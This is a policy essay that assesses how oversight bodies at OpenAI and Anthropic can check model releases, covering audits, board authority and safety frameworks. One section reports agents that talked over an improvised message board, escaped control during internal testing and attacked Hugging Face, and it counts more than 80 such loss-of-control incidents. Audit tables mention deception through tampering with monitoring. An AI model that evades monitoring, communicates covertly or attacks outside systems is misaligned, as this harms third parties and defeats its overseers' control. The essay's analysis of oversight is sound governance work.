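Members' time is the easiest part of a body's capacity to estimate. Suppose the evaluation of Tern runs to 300 pages and a careful reader needs three minutes a page, or 15 hours. Schuett and colleagues describe boards whose members work one or two hours a week and others whose members work 15 to 20. Over a three-week review, a member working one or two hours a week has three to six hours and can't finish reading. A member working 15 to 20 has 45 to 60 hours, which leaves time to question the testers and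 think about the answer. The judge should make this estimate for the busiest month of the year, when two models may arrive at once.

Staff can make up for some of the members' lack of time. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research, ran meetings and drafted reports for Axon's board. Tern's committee could manage with two or three analysts, as long as they don't have to go back to the product team to be promoted.

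A board's budget should cover at least one outside opinion on each major model. Meta's Oversight Board has had about $20 million a year, while some boards have essentially nothing. A company may well offer to pay for outside tests whenever the board asks, but this arrangement works only until the board wants a test that the company would prefer not to run.

The committee also needs its own lawyer. The company's lawyers represent the company, and their advice may determine whether a model needs a review at all, as in the exemption that Mira Murati described in court. If the committee disagrees with such advice, its own lawyer can explain whether its objection has legal merit.

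Access to raw results matters more than any of this. A manager might write that Tern "showed limited success" at breaking into networks, when the log shows that it succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts and that 6 of the 13 failures happened because the test server crashed. Excluding those 6, Tern succeeded in half of its attempts (7 of 14). The committee would learn this only from the log or from the person who ran the test.

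Employees may also know things that no test recorded. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, who might prefer it to a journalist if the information is itself dangerous. They warn that this role is delicate and that a board could easily make things worse. Employees have to know about the channel and trust it, and at least one board member needs experience handling such reports. Anyone judging a board should find out whether messages go straight to its members or first pass through the company's human resources department.

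### Checking the information the body receives

Even a well-staffed committee can't verify everything itself. It can get help from internal audit, a unit that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board of directors. Banks and listed companies have used such units for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could adopt one.

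Audits can examine models, the systems around them or governance. For Tern, a model audit would check whether the break-in tests measured what they were supposed to, a system audit would check whether the company would notice a customer using Tern to attack a hospital, and a governance audit would check whether the right people had approved the release. Governance audits are the cheapest and their findings stay valid the longest, but on their own they can be badly misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but had left a known security hole open.

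How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the auditor sees. Gomez and colleagues use four categories of information:

- Structural information, such as charters and minutes, shows how the company intends to make decisions.
- Procedural information, such as test protocols, shows how it means to carry them out.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people really do.
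- Technical information, such as logs and model weights, shows how the model and its safeguards behave.

An auditor who gets only the first two can confirm that Tern's developer has a sensible release procedure, but can't tell whether anyone followed it. Companies have good reason to guard the technical material, because a thief with Tern's weights could run it without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues propose isolated clean rooms where auditors can examine such material but not copy it. They also propose limiting access by time and quantity. OpenAI has already given Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, limited access of this sort to the hidden reasoning of two models.

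They favour an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. The chief auditor knows the company and has access to its confidential information, while the specialists add skills and credibility. This seems sensible, but their paper compares designs without testing them at an AI company. Speed may be the main difficulty. High-risk areas typically get an audit once a year, but the paper cites a gap of about 110 days between major model releases. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and Tern's committee allows itself only three.

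An outside auditor can also help. Miles Brundage, one of the nine people who resigned from Axon's board, is the lead author of the January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing. He and his colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical length and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
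| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; decision records, test logs and interviews across the company | Sloppiness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
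| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

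The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

An oversight body learns much more from a level 2 audit than from a level 1 audit. At level 1, the auditor relies mostly on the company's own account of how it makes decisions. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and could report, for example, that Tern's developer followed its own rules for that release. For a company with two flagship models a year, even level 1 audits of both would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million, so a committee with $200,000 to spend would depend on the company to commission them.

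An accurate audit can still mislead the committee if it covers the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the company's system that performs best and misses a riskier one. An auditor might pass the public version of Tern without examining the defence ministry's copy, which refuses fewer requests. Small changes after the audit, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can also make its conclusions outdated.

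They want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. Tern's committee could copy this rule by treating a test as failed if the company won't share the results.

The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want a different way of paying auditors but have not settled on one. Letting the oversight body choose the auditor and receive the full report first would help somewhat, if the body is independent.

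### Reading the record of use

A body that has existed for a few years should have a record of objections, delays, overrides and dissenting votes. That record is the best evidence of how the body behaves, but it is easy to misread.

Suppose Tern's committee has reviewed ten releases and refused none. A rubber stamp would produce that record, but a careful committee that refuses one release in ten on average would also produce it about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Ten approvals are therefore only weak evidence of a rubber stamp. Suspicion is more reasonable after 30 approvals, because the careful committee would have only about a 4% chance of refusing none.

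That calculation assumes that managers submit models without regard to what the committee will think. But managers may learn what the committee refuses and fix those problems before submitting a model. If this lowers the refusal rate to one in fifty, a careful committee has a 55% chance of approving 30 releases in a row. Its lack of refusals would then be a sign of influence. The same record could mean that the worst cases never reached the committee, or that its standards were so low that everything passed.

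To tell these apart, the judge needs to see what happened before the final votes. A committee that demanded more tests for four models, delayed two and attached conditions to five has clearly affected the company's behaviour, even if it never refused anything. One that approved all 30 unanimously on the day it received the file probably hasn't. Frequent refusals are also hard to interpret, because the committee might be strict or nobody might consult it until the model is finished.

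Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal auditor could look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision, and check whether any deployment went ahead despite unresolved concerns or dissent. The second check is especially useful for an advisory body, because its objections may have been good but had no effect. At Axon, a list of approved projects would not have revealed the 8–4 vote.

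Boards also need to recheck old approvals. Erpenbach points out in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system can keep its approval while updates and new connections change what it does, and recommends that boards record at each review whether the system still has the role they approved. An approval of Tern for helping network defenders shouldn't count as approval for it to run unattended on a company's servers.

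Companies can publish much of this record without helping hackers or competitors. A specimen entry for Tern might read:

"The committee received the file on 3 March and refused release on 24 March by four votes to one, because the safeguards against hacking requests were too weak. On 20 April it approved a revised version by three votes to two, and nobody overrode either decision."

The entry gives the dates, votes, general reason and outcome, but omits the successful attacks and the design of the safeguards. A dissenting member could add a paragraph, which the company could check for secrets but not otherwise edit. After Google closed its AI ethics council, the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed a further step for advisory bodies in a Vox article. The board would publish specific recommendations, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads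 to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes the article.

The company will have to delay publishing some entries. If the committee refuses a model because of a flaw that also affects one already on the market, the company should fix the flaw before describing it publicly. Entries on models that only staff use are more difficult, since even a date may reveal to competitors how far along the company is. For these, the company could publish yearly totals of reviews, refusals and overrides, and give the full entries to the directors and the auditor. It should also state how many entries it has withheld, so that readers don't assume few reviews took place.

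## Applying the tests to OpenAI

OpenAI has two oversight bodies with similar names. The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of OpenAI leaders who review test results and safeguards and advise the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can halt a release. OpenAI earned its oversight point on Stanford's transparency index by describing only the advisory group, which is much weaker than the committee.

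Under a structure adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. OpenAI had originally planned to free the business from the nonprofit's oversight, but changed its plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. Both then agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments on safety and control. These commitments appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes from these two documents.

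### What each body may do

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, the advisory group reads a report on what a model can do. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the group also reads a report on its safeguards. The group can then recommend deployment, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes "all final decisions", including whether to deploy. They can decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

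The committee has more power. According to the California Attorney General, it oversees and reviews OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on these matters. The Delaware Department of Justice says the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

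One usual way around a refusal is to loosen a threshold before the committee meets. Managers would gain little by doing so here, because the committee can go beyond the thresholds.

| | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | OpenAI leaders whom the chief executive or a delegate appoints | Directors of the nonprofit |
| If it objects to a release | The chief executive may go ahead | The company must hold the release |
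| If it stays silent | The chief executive may go ahead | Unclear from the published documents |
| Who can change its powers | The chief executive or a delegate | Probably the nonprofit's board, after notifying California |

### Scope

The Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. OpenAI sets thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, speed up AI research, and help make biological or chemical weapons. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating falls outside it, so OpenAI would have to deal with that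 problem under other policies.

Of the twelve decisions in Tern's year, the two flagship releases would certainly count, because the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. Another eight might count. The framework's examples include new features, agents that only staff use, and updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, but each comes with a qualifier such as "significant" or "substantial". The cheaper chips and the extra filter would not count. The total could therefore be anything from 2 to 10, depending on how the qualifiers are interpreted. The advisory group makes the final determination in ambiguous cases, which is better than leaving it to the product team, but someone still has to bring those cases to the group's attention.

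The group does not review most design decisions. OpenAI may schedule an early review during training if it expects severe risk, but the group would not automatically review a plan to train Tern on hacking exercises.

The committee's scope is broader on paper, since it includes "model development". But "safety and security" is undefined, so the limits of that scope depend on a written consent that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, complained in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the committee's powers were either under-defined or defined somewhere the public couldn't read. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish the consent and to disclose whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

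The advisory group does well on the scope test for public releases of powerful models and less well for other decisions. For the committee, most answers have to be "unknown" because outsiders can't confirm that any particular decision falls within its remit, though that remit may be very wide.

### Two frameworks and internal use

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The two policies differ most on internal use.

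| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a deployment | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice | Refers readers to the older framework |
| Role of the Safety and Security Committee | May review decisions and demand reports; the full board may reverse a decision | Sees material changes to the framework |
| Internal deployment | Covers significant internal agents that are much more capable than earlier systems | Covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |
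| Models at the highest danger level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down". When that framework came out, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The coalition is right about internal use, but the newer framework is broader in other ways. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's, and adds risks from manipulation and loss of control.

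The legal difference between OpenAI's two documents is more worrying. California can seek up to $1 million per violation if OpenAI breaks the newer one, the framework it published under the state's law. OpenAI's stronger promises about internal use are in the older document, which has weaker legal backing.

Under the newer framework, a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI doesn't name the person or body that approves it. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the framework. The committee sees material changes "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't promise to wait for its consent.

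Neither of OpenAI's two safety frameworks mentions the committee's power to halt a release. The older one predates the restructuring by six months, which explains its omission, but the newer one came out seven months after the agreements. An engineer at OpenAI who read only these documents could reasonably conclude that the chief executive makes the final decision unless the full board intervenes.

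### Authority

OpenAI's advisory group can approve the descriptions of the dangers OpenAI tests for, and it decides whether doubtful cases fall under the framework. It only advises on releases, so it would rank as "consulted" on the scale of authority, or slightly lower when leadership decides without it.

On paper, the committee has binding authority over managers, but it is unclear whether they need its approval to release a model or may release it unless the committee halts them. The memorandum describes the approval right as "effective" and "consistent with current practice", which leaves some room for argument. The contract should settle the matter, but OpenAI has not made it public, though it had to send it to the California attorney general.

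There is some evidence that OpenAI does wait for the committee's review before releasing models. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had sometimes delayed models by asking for more data before its "final review". This sounds more like a right to approve releases than a power to stop them in an emergency.

The Foundation's full board is the body most likely to override the committee. The directors defined the committee's authority in a written consent, which they can ordinarily amend or revoke. Nine of the eleven directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sit on the company's board. If an ordinary majority is enough, six directors could overrule the committee, and all six could be people who also have duties to the company.

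Several commitments make this harder. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The notice requirement does not let California block a change, but the California Attorney General also obtained OpenAI's commitment that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. Abolishing that power would therefore look like a breach, but overruling the committee once might not.

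The company's certificate of incorporation adds a duty that is rare in business. On safety and security, its directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests. Directors therefore can't justify releasing Tern because the company needs the revenue, but they could argue that hospitals need it to find their security holes. A director might sincerely believe that argument while knowing that a release would also benefit the company financially. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) observes that the leading AI companies all purport to benefit humanity, so the mission alone does little to settle a dispute about a particular launch.

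The committee passes the authority test in relation to managers, but its protection from the full nonprofit board depends on an unpublished consent, an unpublished contract and the willingness of two attorneys general to act.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors have already used a much larger power, the power to dismiss the chief executive, but their decision did not stand. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Some of the distrust concerned what he had told directors about the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, because the nonprofit controlled the company and neither investors nor employees had a vote.

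Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who voted him out left the board. One of the directors who voted for the dismissal testified in the Musk trial. Piedmont Exedra reports that this director was among the witnesses who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

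The directors could do little with their legal power once employees and Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, sided with Altman. The same could happen to a committee that blocked the release of an important model, especially if employees were waiting to sell shares at a price that depended on the launch.

But the episode is better evidence about the Foundation's power to replace the company's leaders, which it still has, than about its committee's power to delay a product. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens everyone's job, whereas few engineers would resign because Tern came out three weeks late. The directors also gave the staff very little explanation, while a committee that delays a model can usually point to a test result.

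### Membership

The advisory group isn't independent, and OpenAI doesn't present it as such. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. If a member opposed Tern in March, leadership could have them off the group by the following March by not reappointing them. This is tolerable for a panel of expert advisers but would be a serious defect in a body with a veto.

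The memorandum's only rule about the committee's independence from the company's board is that the committee's chair may not sit on that board. The chair, Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, meets this rule. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, the other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. All three were on both boards in September 2026. If they still formed the rest of the committee, people with duties to the company held three of its four seats.

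*Not For Private Gain* says that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the start of that month had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, was among the four committee members named in 2024. His tie is through Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. Citing documents from the Musk trial, *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page published a year after the restructuring, adds that he owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. By *Not For Private Gain*'s count, the committee still looked more independent than the board it came from.

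Within a year of the restructuring, OpenAI also had to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. On 9 September, several weeks before the deadline, it named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board alone. The coalition's complaint that OpenAI had yet to find anyone is therefore out of date. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment "the bare minimum", which is numerically correct, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. But Christiano adds expertise that a committee judging dangerous models needs.

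Serving only on the nonprofit's board also protects Kolter and Christiano from being removed by investors. The company's shareholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. They have no such power over the Foundation's directors.

The Foundation's wealth creates a subtler conflict. At the restructuring it held a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If a delay cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on paper. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. The members wouldn't lose the money themselves, so the incentive is probably weaker than if they owned shares, but the Foundation's grants depend on that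 money.

Kolter, the chair, passes the membership test, but the committee as a whole doesn't quite pass. OpenAI has not published the committee's quorum or voting rules, so outsiders can't tell whether his vote is ever decisive or whether the other members could meet without him.

### Capacity

The committee has excellent rights to information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge. If the two can't agree on what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of analysts, it could ask the Foundation's board to demand them from the company.

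Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI, and noted that the Foundation still had no chief executive. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced work mostly on grants and general operations. The committee may well borrow OpenAI's engineers, but those engineers return to working under OpenAI's managers afterwards.

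Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. The remark is weak evidence for that, because Taylor was answering a narrower question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the company's products.

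OpenAI acknowledged to California investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At two hours each, reviewing them would take a committee member roughly 160 hours, or four full working weeks, on top of reviewing releases. Part-time directors can't do this, so without their own staff, they depend on OpenAI's managers to choose which incidents they see.

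The advisory group has fewer problems because its members work at OpenAI, can order deeper tests and may seek outside opinions. But *OpenAI Report Card* lists the Preparedness team among four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. If nobody has taken over the team's work, the group will have less evidence to review.

### The committee's record

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee acts. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and many other times when a request for information had the same effect. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise severely critical, called this encouraging and rated OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to require safeguards.

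The testimony makes it unlikely that the committee is a pure rubber stamp, but it leaves out most of the information needed to judge the committee. OpenAI hasn't said how many models the committee reviewed, which ones it delayed, for how long or why. Two formal delays in 10 reviews would suggest an active committee, while two in 100 would suggest a fairly inactive one, unless it settled most problems informally.

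It would also help to know what the advisory group recommended. Holding both models showed independence if the group had wanted to release them, but if the group already had doubts, the committee may only have confirmed a decision that managers were about to make. The lack of pushback is similarly ambiguous, since managers may respect the committee, or it may never have asked for a delay that hurt the company.

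### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested a different part of the system, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing, with no release involved. The important facts for judging oversight are when someone at OpenAI could have stopped the work. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's statements and press reports that Not For Private Gain collected.

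| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board | The team, which didn't understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | Responders, who advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it | Not public |
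| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests | Not public |
| Later in July | Agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Nobody; OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack | OpenAI, which said the committee would oversee the investigation |

No public evidence shows that the committee knew of the earlier warnings, and its only known role began after the attack. Either the company failed to tell the members in June, or they knew and showed poor judgement by letting the tests continue. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date the committee first heard about the escaped agents.

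The decision to restart the test on 7 July shows the clearest gap in the design. The committee can halt releases, but this was not a release. Its remit over "model development" probably covered the decision, yet no published rule required OpenAI to bring it to the members. It would be easy to write a rule that, after a model gets around its restrictions, nobody may resume the work until the committee, or a person it designates, has approved the repair.

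OpenAI made substantial changes afterwards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, isolated its research systems more tightly, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The company explained that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run or test in which models used tools. It has expanded that monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

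One of the new rules is good oversight design. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, responders who were uncertain let a run continue. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI's description of the new safeguards doesn't mention the committee.

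On 16 November 2026, California sued both OpenAI and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the state's investigation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. The company has said that it is strengthening its safeguards and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

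California brought its claims under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the 2025 memorandum. It is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI, though courts can count violations in other ways. The court orders California wants could matter far more, because they could impose testing controls that the committee either didn't know it needed to demand or chose not to.

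### Astra and the missing documents

Soon after the attack, OpenAI had to apply its own rules to Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model to receive it.

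In this case, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't contain those safeguards because OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became so capable, but didn't. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and it restarted its largest training run ten days later.

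Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of improvising. OpenAI could answer that it had paused much of the work on Astra and required its strictest security for the rest, and that the framework doesn't say where it has to specify the safeguards. Both points have some merit. But a rule that halts work until the company has written a standard offers little protection if the company can write the standard, judge that it has met it and resume within weeks. An independent committee should make that judgement. Under the framework, the chief executive makes it on the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026.

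OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The cancellation is the best recent evidence that somebody at OpenAI will refuse a release under high commercial pressure. But the committee's part in the Astra decisions does not appear to be public, so the cancellation can't count as evidence for or against the committee.

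OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could fill some of these gaps. The company promised California a public report at least once a year, which would make the first due around the end of October 2026. It doesn't appear to have published one by early December. Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover how the committee has used its powers, what resources it has and when it learned of the summer's incidents. The memorandum requires only that the report show progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

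## Applying the tests to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic has no equivalent of the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. Its best-known oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the company's directors, but managers usually decide on a release first and tell the trust afterwards. Google DeepMind and Microsoft describe internal groups that approve models or products, but disclose very little about who belongs to these groups or who can overrule them.

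### How Anthropic's trust works

The trust owns one Class T share, which has no economic value and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. But the share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board of directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the company's planned stock market flotation. Trustees who disliked Tern could act only through those directors, who would have to win a board vote.

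In early October 2026 the trust's directors might have lost a vote on releasing Tern. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists seven board seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The chief executive breaks ties, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three directors had opposed the release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei would have decided. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could have won four to three. The trust had effectively given up its majority for more than four months by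 not appointing anyone.

Even a full set of four directors gives the trust only influence rather than control, because directors owe their duties to the company and don't have to vote as the trustees would like.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust is opaque and can stop company decisions. For an ordinary release, the trust seems able to do this only indirectly, through the board. Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes that the notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. Giving a defence ministry a copy of Tern might well count as a transfer, but offering Tern on Anthropic's own website probably wouldn't.

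### Who can weaken the trust

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as amended in September 2026, protects the trust fairly well. loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trustees. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

The weak point is probably the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. A separate voting agreement was also unpublished then, and loops thinks it might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

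Just before Anthropic's flotation closes, the seven co-founders' company will receive a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees will receive shares with votes on only a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

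If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can set the trust aside are largely the people it is supposed to check. The founders would still need the employees' support, which is some protection, but the employees may not be a strong check on them. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the directors in 2023, and Anthropic's staff will own shares whose value depends on new models.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. That could take many years, so it is little help to anyone worried about the next model.

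### Who approves a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on its models and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

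There is one important exception. Anthropic may justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little danger because other companies' models pose the same danger anyway. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, both the directors and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

| Situation | Who has to approve | What the trust can do |
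|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Read it afterwards and request an outside review |
| Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk | The directors and the trust as well | Refuse |
| New model released between two reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No approval right in the policy |
| Change to the policy itself | The directors | Give its view when consulted |

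On the scale of authority, the trust is therefore "informed" in the first case and "must approve" in the second. Suppose Tern could also help an amateur make a chemical weapon, and Anthropic argued that a rival's model already offered the same help. If the trustees said nothing, the report would lack their approval and the company could not rely on it. This gives outsiders an actual approval right, which is sensible here because managers under pressure will find "everybody else is doing it" an attractive argument.

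The right is easy to avoid, though. The policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer decide how to interpret it, which presumably includes deciding what counts as a major role. Managers could also write a report arguing that Tern's absolute risk is low, and mention the rival's model only in a footnote. The trust also approves reports rather than models. If a much more capable Tern came out two months after the last report, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't require the directors or the trust to approve that analysis.

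The officer's position is harder to rate. The policy lists approving relevant development and deployment decisions among the officer's duties, so approval seems to require both the officer and the chief executive, and either could refuse. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The officer also has less than a veto, because nothing in the policy stops the chief executive from replacing an officer who refuses to approve Tern.

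### Anthropic's scope

The policy would cover fewer of the twelve decisions in Tern's year than one might expect from its length. It would cover the two flagship releases, and probably the ministry's copy as well, because the officer also reviews major contracts.

Internal deployments get a later and less thorough review. A Risk Report covers a model that only staff use if its risks, from sabotage by the model itself or from automated research, go well beyond those of earlier models. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The successor to Tern that writes training software might qualify. But the company may publish its analysis up to 30 days after determining that a model qualifies, and it covers internal deployments made between two reports in the later report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on review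 before internal deployment, so some check evidently happens earlier. The policy doesn't require the company to tell the trust before it deploys a model internally.

Dropping Tern's refusals for security customers would be covered by a promise either to keep safeguards as the last Risk Report described them or to "track and report noteworthy changes". A report of a change made in February might therefore not reach the trust until June.

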